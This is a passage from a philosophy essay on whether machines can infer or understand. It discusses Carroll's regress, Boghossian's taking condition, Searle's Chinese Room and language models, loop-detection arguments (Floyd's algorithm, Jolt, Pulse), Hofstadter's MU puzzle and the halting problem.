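The string machine writes "Q" when it has the lines "P" and "if P then Q", but nothing in it registers that those lines support "Q". A defender of the dilemma argument can object, following Lewis, that a reasoner has to see this support, while a mechanism only moves on to its next state. But even for people, it is hard to say what seeing this support contributes to reasoning.

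### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote the Alice books, published a comic dialogue about this problem in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles writes down a small piece of geometry, slightly shortened here:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

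The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and writes this down as C. The Tortoise grants C, but points out that he could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z must be true if all three are. Achilles adds that conditional as D, and the same doubt arises about A, B, C and D together. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

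Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response to Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, although serious logicians had immediately taken up another of his paradoxes the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

Achilles goes wrong by adding premises. However many he has, someone still has to infer the conclusion from them, and that step is not another premise. The string machine works because its instruction to copy the part after "then" is separate from the lines on its list. If an engineer replaced the instruction with the line "if P and (if P then Q), then Q", the machine would have a longer list but would write nothing. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer means "learning to do something".

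People, then, must also take some steps without first establishing that the steps are good. This removes one apparent difference between people and machines. It doesn't show that every such step is an inference, since Ben also came to a belief about rain without an extra premise when he hit his head.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) tries to say what makes a step an inference. He considers a man who remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. The man reasons quickly and with little effort, but he still does it himself, unlike the processing in his visual system. Boghossian proposes a "taking condition", under which a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it.

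In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) considers what happens when one thought leads to another without the thinker taking the first to support the second. His main example is a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. Boghossian uses the case against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who holds that reasoning consists of transitions between mental representations on the basis of their content. The man's second thought does arise from the content of his first, yet he infers nothing. Requiring that the first thought really support the second would not help, because people who reason badly are still reasoning. Boghossian concludes that the man lacks a state of taking one thought to support the other.

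The depressive example also tests the idea that a conclusion must depend on its grounds. As Boghossian describes him, the depressive doesn't meet this requirement, because he would still believe in the world's suffering if he found out that he hadn't been having fun. One could change the example so that a fault in his brain makes the belief in suffering come and go with the belief in fun. But he would then hold it regardless of what he read about wars and famines, so it still wouldn't follow the evidence across many changes. If his belief responded correctly to all of that evidence too, it would no longer be obvious that he was only associating one thought with another.

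Boghossian also requires taking because people are responsible for how well they reason. Nobody blames a person for bad digestion, because she doesn't control it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, excludes "machine inferences" because at best we hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for them. He also excludes animals, so he disagrees with Kornblith, who counts the piping plover's behavior as reasoning. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, and stops doing so for a visitor it has learned is harmless.

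This excludes machines largely by definition, since Boghossian says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. His idea of control also does not require indeterminism. He requires that you could have reasoned differently "had you thought it desirable to do so", and a deterministic process can satisfy that condition. It is also hard to see why Anna's belief would stop being based on the wet roofs if nobody were entitled to blame her for reasoning badly.

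The taking condition raises problems for human reasoning too. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) point out that children seem to reason before they have any concept of one thing supporting another. They also ask what makes a taking rational. A detective who takes the fingerprints on a weapon to support the butler's guilt seems to have inferred this from more general beliefs about fingerprints. If so, that earlier inference needed its own taking, and so on. Finally, they ask what the taking contributes to an inference, since treating it as a further premise leads to Carroll's regress.

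Boghossian answers that the most basic takings are intuitions. It strikes a thinker that whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are true, "Q" must be true, so she doesn't have to infer it. He adds that a general attitude can guide a person without serving as a premise. A tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, she plays a backhand without reasoning from her intention. Such guidance can also be tacit. Someone may unlock a phone while thinking about something else, and recall the rules only if it fails to open.

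The tennis example stops the regress by treating the taking as a standing readiness to respond in a certain way. But the string machine's rule is also a standing readiness, so the more a taking resembles the tennis player's intention, the easier it is for a machine to have one. To preserve a difference here, Boghossian imagines a creature whose brain is hard-wired to go in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. He denies that this step would be an inference, because the creature has no impression that the axioms support the theorem. He seems right about the creature, but an impression of support could also be hard-wired.

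Several philosophers would give up the condition. Crispin Wright (2012) recommended dropping it in his reply to Boghossian. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for everything people ordinarily know by inference, and that one can understand inference without it. Any replacement has to explain an oddity that Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, discusses. Something is badly wrong with a person who infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. McHugh and Way reply that this is irrational in its own right, and that explaining it doesn't require a taking behind every inference. They distinguish the taking condition from several weaker ones:

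| Condition | What inferring *q* from *p* requires | Does the string machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking | The thinker represents *p* as supporting *q*, and concludes *q* because of this | No |
| Consequence | She represents *p* as supporting *q*, perhaps simply in making the inference | Only if having the rule counts as representing support |
| Commitment | Her inference commits her to *p*'s supporting *q* | Only in the sense that its output is defensible if *p* supports *q* |
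| Negative | She does not represent *p* as failing to support *q* | Yes, because it represents nothing about support |
| Treating | She uses *p* in a way that would be appropriate only if it supported *q* | Yes |

McHugh and Way accept that reasoners treat their premises as supporting their conclusions and commit themselves to that support being real. They don't claim that inference involves nothing more, so a machine that meets these conditions might still not reason.

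An engineer could also build a machine that meets the taking condition, at least in form. Before writing "Q", it would compare its lines with a catalogue of valid forms and, if they matched one, store a record that those lines support "Q". It would write "Q" only if it found that record. The comparison would follow a rule that the machine had not checked, but Carroll's regress shows that people's checking must end somewhere too. A critic can still object that the stored record is not *about* support and is just a mark that triggers another mark. Searle's Chinese Room argument extends this objection to all programs.

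### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers said such programs literally understood the stories.

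In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself as the computer. He sits in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the Chinese writing includes a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand. He says that in the Chinese case he understands nothing, even though he has everything a program could give him.

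The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the argument as a set of premises. Searle uses "Strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
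3. So strong AI is false.

Searle draws the wider conclusion that syntax is never enough for semantics. He says the argument applies both to Schank's work and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena".

Searle holds that the brain is a machine that thinks, and that other machines could think if they had the same causal powers. He denies only that running a program is enough for thinking. His argument therefore does not support the dilemma argument, since the brain chemistry he credits with producing understanding could be entirely deterministic.

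Searle uses "understanding" to mean knowing what words mean, so that one's thoughts are about the things the words refer to, such as restaurants and hamburgers. He assumes from the start that the Chinese room uses Chinese reliably and flexibly. He later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support that version.

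The man would learn no Chinese even if his rules involved throwing dice. The rulebook could list six replies to a question, and he could throw a die to choose one. With enough time and paper, he could even run a language model by calculating the score of every possible next character and throwing dice to pick one.

Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, object to Searle's step from one program to all programs. The Church-Turing thesis concerns calculations that start from a fixed input and end with an output. Modern programs accept new input while they run, consult clocks and sources of true randomness, and may even have their instructions replaced. Petters and Jung conclude that each kind of program needs separate examination. They are right about the thesis, but Searle's argument needs only a man who can follow the instructions, and a man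 can consult a clock, throw dice or swap one page of rules for another. Petters and Jung also suggest that someone in constant exchange with the outside world, who was allowed to keep notes, might work out what the symbols meant. He might, but Searle could answer that the man would learn this through his own curiosity and knowledge of English, which a computer lacks.

### Who or what might understand in the room

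The reply Searle met most often is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

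This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any process in him understands. A similar assumption fails for chess. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written steps that a person could carry out without knowing they had anything to do with chess. Suppose someone memorises the steps and wins a game. To explain why he won, we would have to mention the threats to his opponent's king, but he doesn't know that the game has kings. A process in him played good chess, although he doesn't know how to play.

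Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, uses the theory of computation to support the systems reply. When a general-purpose computer runs a calculator program, it performs two computations at once: it interprets the program's rules, and it performs the addition they describe. Both are descriptions of the same physical events, and neither is more real than the other. The man in the room can report what it is like to interpret rules, but his report does not cover the second computation. Yee adds that this justifies only half of the systems reply, because it shows that something other than the man might understand Chinese, and further evidence is needed to show that it does.

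Searle also objected that the reply would make his stomach a thinker, because one can describe digestion as information processing with an input, a program and an output. But no one has found a way to interpret digestion as giving sensible answers to new questions about restaurants, and Haugeland's trillion codes show how rarely an arbitrary interpretation makes sense. Searle also said that the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows. If someone asks in Chinese what the customer ordered, the answer is about a hamburger.

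*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticises the systems reply on different grounds, namely that the reply doesn't say where the understanding is or how to measure it. A Chinese speaker could ask the room for 7,823 plus 4,567, or any other sum. No finite rulebook could list all the answers, so the rulebook would have to contain a general method. The paper therefore proposes to measure how far a system generalises beyond what it has memorised. This is a good measure of reliable and flexible use, but Searle would say that a general method for sums is still just a set of rules about shapes.

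The robot reply connects the program to the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for hamburgers could depend on real hamburgers, and the robot could go and fetch one. Searle pointed out that this reply concedes that symbol handling alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more Chinese symbols.

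Searle's point about the concession is correct, but his answer to the robot again relies on what the man knows. If a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with things outside, those connections exist whether or not the man knows about them. A nerve cell in Anna's eye doesn't know it is helping her see roofs. The older paper *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) also argues that Searle grants the man too much, since the man understands his English instructions and knows that Chinese is a language. A real processor has no such knowledge, so we can infer little about it from what the man can or can't learn. The paper holds that, after Searle, anyone who says a symbol-handling system understands has to give positive reasons. It does not conclude that the room understands.

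### Brains, water pipes and causal powers

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the story. If this system doesn't understand, it seems she doesn't either. Searle replaced the cells with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to a book, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand. He said the simulation copies only the order of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce thoughts.

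Absurdity is weak evidence here, because a brain, viewed as a mass of cells, doesn't look as if it could understand a story either. In a comment published with Searle's article, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a speaker's brain cells one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. She would keep talking as before, and Searle would apparently have to say that at some point her words stopped meaning anything. Searle could accept this, but he would then have to say which property of the cells had mattered, and he leaves that to future science.

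Searle's underlying claim is that a program's only causal power is to produce the next stage of the formalism when a machine runs it. He compares understanding with lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, so a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

A rulebook on a shelf can't answer questions, but a running program is a physical process. Yee holds that the program itself is only a description of a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers made the same point in 1996 with a parody: recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody shows that a process can have properties its formal description lacks, but not that a running program has the properties understanding requires. A recipe calls for flour, whereas the same program can run on silicon, water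 pipes or a man with a pencil. These all share the pattern in which each state leads to the next.

The disagreement is about whether the right pattern is enough for understanding, and the answer depends on what "understanding" means. The right pattern is enough for reliable and flexible use. It may also be enough for grasping why something is so, if that depends on which considerations would change the thinker's conclusion, but the thinker's states would still need meanings. Searle's comparison with photosynthesis is most persuasive when "understanding" means conscious experience.

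The other-minds reply is that behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so if it is enough for people, it should be enough for computers. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. This is fair, since testing negative for a disease is different from being healthy. But his account makes detection very difficult. He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that a program fully accounted for its behaviour. That discovery counts against the robot only if we already know that a program can't produce a mind. Nerve cells may fully account for a Chinese speaker's behaviour, but nobody concludes that she understands nothing.

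### Whether language models understand

Language models have brought Searle's thought experiment closer to reality, since they can answer questions about almost any story in fluent Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether these models understand. Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "understand."

Many sceptics use "understanding" to mean a connection between words and the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system of pure symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extended the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without seeing what they are about. They concluded that a system that learns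 only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Bender and Koller used "meaning" for the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more exact version. A person can mention the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", as a copy editor does, or use it to say something about Paris. When she uses it, she can check what she says against the facts, directly or through other people. The paper argues that a language model only mentions sentences and never uses them, because it works entirely in a "quoted environment" of human sentences, and its readers supply the meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the blunter thesis in its title.

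The claim about a quoted environment fits a model that only receives and produces text. It fits much less well when a model writes a program, predicts that it will pass a test, runs the test, and corrects the program when it fails. Such a model has compared a sentence with something other than a sentence, although Searle would call the test result more symbols. Learning from text doesn't rule out reference either. Everything Anna knows about Epicurus comes from words, and she can still have beliefs about him. But she also has eyes and a life among other people, and it is unclear how much of that background is needed for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) separates several kinds of grounding, including referential, sensorimotor and communicative. A person blind from birth can talk about red, so a lack of sensory contact does not by itself prove a lack of reference.

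Other researchers use "understanding" to mean having an internal model of what the words describe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who take understanding to consist of causal knowledge about concepts, held in mental models of the world and the self. On such accounts, a language model could answer well and still lack understanding if its internal representations were poor. The paper finds good reasons for scepticism, but it accepts, in reply to one sceptical argument, that complicated subsidiary goals can emerge from a simple one. So we cannot tell what a system had to represent to predict well just from the fact that it learned by predicting the next word.

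Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models capture important aspects of meaning through the relations among their internal states. The journalist Robert Wright takes a similar position in his newsletter Nonzero, where he says that a system understands if it processes information with structures that function much like those people use. He leaves conscious experience aside. He thinks that language models can represent what symbols mean, which Searle said programs could not do, and that they have "fatally undermined" the Chinese Room. A reader objected that calling something a map of meanings doesn't make it one. The objection is sound, and answering it requires looking inside a model to find out what its internal states respond to and what they affect. *A Categorical Analysis* concedes that models are systematically sensitive to relations of meaning, but denies that these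 relations amount to the kind of meaning human thought has.

A third group doubts that good performance is much evidence of understanding. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), the philosopher O'Connor thinks that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is a fellow participant in what Wittgenstein called language games. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Van Rooij and Guest call current systems "decoys" because success on particular tasks can mislead researchers into seeing human-like thought. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, went further, writing that computation "cannot understand anything at all" and that machines had made almost no progress in carrying knowledge from one domain to another. His Chinese Room argument does not depend on that second claim, which is out of date because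 one model can now move from law to cookery to programming in a single conversation, and AI systems have proved theorems such as L = BPL.

The dilemma argument concerns yet another sense of understanding, grasping why something is so. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that many philosophers of knowledge define understanding as a grasp of explanatory connections. It also reports a claim by Sambrotta (2025) that language models follow statistical patterns and not genuine norms of inference, so they can appear to reason without doing so. But a process can follow a pattern and a norm at once, as an adding machine does. A model's probabilities could likewise meet a standard for inference if they changed with the evidence as they should, whether or not the wording was familiar.

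## The argument that machines stay in loops and people leave them

The loop argument relies on something easier to observe than whether a thinker grasps a reason, namely whether she stops. Its simplest form uses a program that consists of a label, START, and one instruction, GOTO START, which sends the computer back to the label. A computer runs this program until someone switches it off, but a person who works through it in her head soon sees that nothing will ever change, and stops. Defenders of the argument conclude that she has done something that no computation can do. In steps:

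1. A computer that executes this program never stops.
2. A person can execute the same program, and she does stop.
3. If her thinking were only computation, she would never stop either.
4. So her thinking is not only computation.

A defender of the argument can accept that some mental work, such as long division, is computation. He claims only that a person can carry out a computation without being confined to it. The looping program contains no mistake, and a computer that left the loop would not be following the program.

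### Executing a program and examining it

The argument fails because "execute" means different things in its two premises. In premise 1, the program alone fixes what the computer does next. The processor keeps a record of which instruction is due, and that record endlessly returns to the same value. In premise 2, the person reads the program. Her next thought depends on the two lines, her memory of the last pass, her knowledge of what GOTO means, and how bored she is.

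Both senses of "execute" apply to both computers and people:

| | The program alone fixes every next step | Something else reads the program and works through it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | never stops | can stop |
| Person | would never stop | can stop |

The argument compares a computer in the left column with a person in the right one. If the two lines alone determined what a person's brain did next, she would be catatonic. Nobody can load a program into a brain this way, but the brain could still be running some other program. A computer can run a second program that reads the two lines, carries them out step by step, and records each situation it reaches. When a situation recurs, the second program prints "endless loop" and stops.

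The defender may object that the second program isn't executing the first, since it stops when the instruction is to go back. But the person who stops also disobeys that instruction, so if she still counts as having executed the program, the computer does too.

Some versions add a comment to the program stating that only something non-computational can leave the loop. A reader who stops does not prove that she is non-computational, because the comment may be false. If it had said that only left-handed people can leave the loop, a right-handed reader would have stopped just as easily. A computer can also take such comments into account. A language model given the two lines and the comment can explain that the program never ends and that the comment is false.

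### How a program can detect a loop

The second program must check whether a situation has occurred before. It could store every situation and compare each new one with the whole list, but the list might become very long. A method that the computer scientist Donald Knuth credited to Robert Floyd stores only two situations at a time. Two pointers follow the same process, a slow one that moves one step per round and a fast one that moves two, and the program compares them after each round.

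Suppose the state of a process is a number from 0 to 10. At each step, the process squares the number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Starting from 0, it gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on. For example, 5 leads to 4 because 5² + 1 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 4.

| Round | Slow pointer | Fast pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
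| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The pointers meet at 4 after four rounds. By then the slow pointer has taken four steps and the fast one eight, so the process was at 4 after four steps and again after eight. Since each number determines the next, the process will keep coming back to 4 forever.

If the process has a loop, the pointers are certain to meet. Once both are in the loop, the fast pointer gains one step on the slow one in every round until it catches up. If the process ends instead, the fast pointer reaches the end first and the program reports that there is no loop. With START, GOTO START, the situation is the same after every step, so the pointers meet in the first round.

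This refutes the claim that no computation can leave the loop. The detector's report also depends on its grounds, because the detector would not have reported a loop if the process had ended. But it doesn't understand why a repeated state means an endless run, just as the string machine doesn't understand why "Q" follows from its premises. The person may well understand this, but the defender needs evidence of it other than the person's stopping, because a simple program can stop too.

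Engineers have used the same idea to rescue frozen software. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic et al.) quotes an email from a colleague at MIT whose word processor froze after an hour of unsaved work. He paused the program, set its next instruction to one just past the loop, and let it continue. The word processor recovered, and he saved his document.

Their system, Jolt, does this automatically. When a user suspects that a program is stuck, Jolt attaches to it and compares the program's state at the start of each pass through the loop with its state at the start of the previous pass. If the two states are the same, Jolt reports an endless loop and offers to move the program past it. The researchers tried Jolt on eight endless loops in five programs. It detected seven, each in less than a second. Leaving the loop always produced more useful output than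 shutting the program down, and in two of the eight cases the output was identical to that of the developers' later, corrected version.

Jolt missed the eighth loop because something in the program's state changed on every pass. A person might still see that such a loop is endless. Suppose a program sets *x* to 1 and *y* to 0, then adds 1 to *y* as long as *x* is not 0. *y* keeps changing, but only *x* determines whether the loop continues, and nothing changes *x*.

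A program can work this out too. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Pulse<sup>∞</sup>, which analyses a program's text without running it. The tool looks for a repeated description that may cover many different states. In the example, the description is "*x* is 1", which holds at the start of every pass whatever the value of *y*. The tool can also detect an endless GOTO loop that adds 1 to a number on each pass, and it does not flag a GOTO that only jumps forward.

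Vanegue and colleagues ran the tool on more than 100 million lines of code and found over 30 previously unreported endless loops or endless chains of self-calls. One was in a Linux driver. If a data size check fails, the driver waits a tenth of a second and jumps back to a label called "wait", with no limit on how many times it can repeat this. People had written and maintained that code without noticing the problem. The tool also raised 203 false alarms, so its users still had to check its reports.

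*EndWatch* (2023), which describes another detector, explains the trade-off in ignoring part of a program's state. A detector that records irrelevant variables may miss an endless loop because the recorded states never match. One that leaves out a relevant variable may report a loop as endless when it would have ended. A person who decides that a task is going nowhere can make the same mistakes, for instance by overlooking a counter that is slowly approaching its limit.

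### Why every closed, finite machine stops or repeats

A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or loop forever if it is closed, meaning that it receives no input. Suppose it has *n* bits of memory, counting everything it stores, including its record of the next instruction. Each bit has two possible values, so the machine has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has passed through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must have occurred twice. Because each state fixes the next, the machine will then repeat the same sequence of states forever. A machine with three bits has eight possible states, so it must stop or repeat one within eight steps.

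The same proof would apply to a brain that had only finitely many possible states, received no input and followed deterministic laws. Such a brain would have to stop or repeat itself. Its owner might think about the GOTO program, see that it loops and move on to other thoughts, but unless her brain stopped, it would eventually return to an earlier state and she would think the same thoughts again in the same order. She wouldn't notice the repetition, because a brain that remembered the earlier round would be in a different state.

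Real brains may not meet these conditions. They constantly receive input from the senses and the rest of the body, and some of their processes may be random. They might also have infinitely many possible states, if quantities such as voltages vary continuously and arbitrarily small differences matter. But a ball on a billiard table would have infinitely many positions in the same sense, and nobody thinks it understands anything. An idealised Turing machine can also avoid repetition, because its tape is unlimited.

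The limit of 2ⁿ steps is also far too large to matter in practice. A 64-bit counter that adds 1 a billion times a second takes about 585 years to return to zero, and with 1,000 bits the number of states has 302 digits. When a computer freezes, it is usually in a much shorter loop that uses a tiny part of its memory. The person who loses patience after two passes of START, GOTO START is also nowhere near her brain's limit, so her leaving the loop is not evidence that she is exempt from it.

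### Leaving a loop without understanding it

Many loops end because something outside them intervenes. If a user runs the GOTO program on an ordinary laptop, the rest of the laptop keeps working. A hardware timer regularly interrupts the processor, which saves its place in the loop and switches to the operating system. The operating system lets other programs run, and it ends the loop if the user asks it to.

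Other devices impose a time limit. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic and Guided Discovery of Algorithms* (2019) describes a system that tries many candidate programs and stops any that run longer than a set time, such as one second. It compares this with the watchdog timers in microprocessors and spacecraft. A typical watchdog counts down towards zero, and a program that is working normally keeps resetting it. If the program gets stuck and the count reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the computer.

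A limit like this can't distinguish an endless task from a long one. *Automatic Repair of Infinite Loops* (2015) used a limit of a million passes, and in one case it wrongly treated a loop as endless when it would have ended. A person who gives up on a jigsaw after an hour may be making the same mistake.

New input can also end a loop. Turing's wheel stops going round when someone moves the lever. A person running the GOTO program in her head will stop if the doorbell rings, whether or not she has seen that the program is endless.

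A device can leave a loop by chance alone. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving on each pass. The probability that it is still in the loop after *k* passes is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 37% after 100 passes and less than 1% after 500. The device will almost certainly leave the GOTO program eventually, but it is just as likely to leave a useful loop. If it had to count 500 ballot papers, one on each pass, it would almost always stop before the end.

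To find out whether someone leaves a loop because it is pointless, we need to give her a repetitive task that has a point and see whether she leaves that too. A night nurse who checks a patient's monitor every half hour may see the same reading each time. She should keep checking, because the reading could change and someone would then need to act. A phone's software also loops deliberately while it waits for someone to touch the screen, and a phone that left this loop would be broken. Someone who understands both tasks will abandon the GOTO program and keep checking the monitor. A detector that reacts only to repetition would abandon both. To tell them apart, it would also have to consider whether new input could arrive and what the task was for.

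Language models show how leaving a loop by chance can differ from making progress. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from an American school mathematics contest to several open models that write out a chain of thought. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 units of text at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers. QwQ-32B, the larger model that served as its teacher, looped in 4%.

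The researchers explain one cause with a simplified case. Suppose that at one point in a problem, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates something it has already written 30% of the time. The student learns that a new step is likely but can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, so it gives each of them 14%, while restating keeps its 30%. Restating is now the most probable option, so at a temperature of zero the student restates. If that leaves it in much the same position as before, it restates again.

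Raising the temperature lets the student pick one of the other steps, and in the experiments it removed most of the looping. But the student still had not learned which step was correct, and its answers remained much longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

They also examined a case in which the small model kept repeating that a "word" in the problem was a pair of letters in alphabetical order. They gave the larger model the text from just before the loop and had it continue, also at a temperature of zero. It made substantial progress and did not get stuck. Neither model was choosing words at random, so the larger one must have continued differently because of what it had learned. This is better evidence of competence than an escape at high temperature, although it doesn't show whether the larger model understood why its next step was a good one.

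### Hofstadter on stepping outside a system

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a richer case for the difference between following rules and seeing where they lead. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he set his readers a puzzle with strings of the letters M, I and U. They start with MI and try to make MU, using four rules:

1. If a string ends in I, you may add U at the end.
2. You may double everything after the M.
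3. You may replace III with U.
4. You may delete UU.

A program that applies the rules in every possible way will produce MIU, MII and other strings, and search them for MU forever. People try for a while and then begin to wonder whether the task is possible. The answer depends on the number of Is, which starts at one. The second rule doubles it, the third reduces it by three, and the other two leave it unchanged. Neither doubling nor subtracting three can turn a number that is not a multiple of three into one that is. MU has no Is, and zero is a multiple of three, so the rules can never produce MU.

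Someone who reasons like this has moved from making strings to thinking about the rules. Hofstadter called this "jootsing", from "jumping out of the system". In *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles quotes Hofstadter's view that escaping from loops seems to be "the antithesis of the mechanical".

A program can make this particular jump. It can try dividing the number of Is in each string by 2, then by 3, and so on, storing only the remainder instead of the whole string. Dividing by 2 doesn't help, because MI has a remainder of 1, but doubling its single I gives a remainder of 0, the same as MU. When the program divides by 3, it finds that the rules lead only to remainders of 1 and 2. MU has a remainder of 0, so the program can report that MU is impossible and stop.

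The defender can point out that a person had the idea of counting Is and wrote it into the program. Rickles generalizes this objection, saying that AI does not appear able to rewrite its own rules unless someone has programmed it to, and that deeper rules then constrain how it does so. But a mechanist thinks the same is true of people. A person who gives up on the puzzle and starts counting Is may be following laws of the brain that she did not write and cannot escape. To use deeper rules as an objection to machines alone, the defender would have to show that people have none, which is what the loop argument was supposed to prove.

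Hofstadter thought that no one could formalise the whole of the endless process of jumping out of systems, "either in a computer or in any finite brain", so the limit applies to people as well. He did not conclude that machines could never jump out of a system, and he looked forward to a day when computers would share in human creativity. Rickles argues for a different limit, which he thinks would apply even to God. A mind that tries to survey everything has to include itself, but the part doing the surveying can never see itself. If he is right, people can step outside many systems but never outside all of them.

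### When the watcher loops as well

A defender may accept that a second program can leave the GOTO loop, but correctly reply that the second program could get stuck in a loop of its own. For example, a program that monitors another by comparing its complete states will go on comparing forever if the monitored program counts upwards without limit. A third program could monitor the second, but it might get stuck too, and Seth bases an argument on this regress.

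The reply replaces the original claim, that no computation could leave START, GOTO START, with the claim that every watcher will get stuck somewhere. The new claim is also false, because an engineer can build a watcher that stops after a million steps and reports "don't know" if it has found nothing. This watcher never gets stuck, but it leaves some questions unanswered.

People face the same choice between continuing and giving up. Until mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody knew whether a search for a counterexample to it would ever end. A mathematician who grew tired of searching could stop, but she still wouldn't know whether a counterexample existed.

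Logicians have proved that no program detects every endless run without error. To distinguish people from machines, a defender of the argument would also have to show that people can always recognise the endless runs that programs miss.

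## What the halting problem proves about machines and people

The theorem that no program detects every endless run without error goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. The usual proof builds a program that gives its own code to a supposed detector and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts.

Suppose an inventor offers a program called Decider. Anyone can give it the text of a program and an input for that program, and it always gives a correct answer, either "stops" or "runs forever". An engineer uses it to write a second program, Contrary, which receives one text as its input and does the following:

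1. It passes the text to Decider twice, once as the program and once as that program's input.
2. If Decider answers "stops", Contrary goes round START, GOTO START forever.
3. If Decider answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.

A program can take a program's text as its input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. So the engineer gives Contrary its own text. Decider must then determine whether Contrary stops when given that text. Contrary runs forever if Decider outputs "stops", and stops if Decider outputs "runs forever". Decider is wrong in both cases, but the inventor promised that it always gives the right answer, so no such program can exist.

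The same construction defeats any real program meant to do Decider's job. For example, a crude decider might follow a program for a million steps and answer "runs forever" if it is still going. The engineer builds Contrary from this decider and gives Contrary its own text as input. Contrary begins by calling the decider, which needs at least a million steps to follow a million steps of any program. When the decider reaches its limit, the copy of Contrary it is following is still running its own call to the decider. The decider therefore answers "runs forever", and Contrary stops. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because a new Contrary built from that decider would stop after a little over a billion steps.

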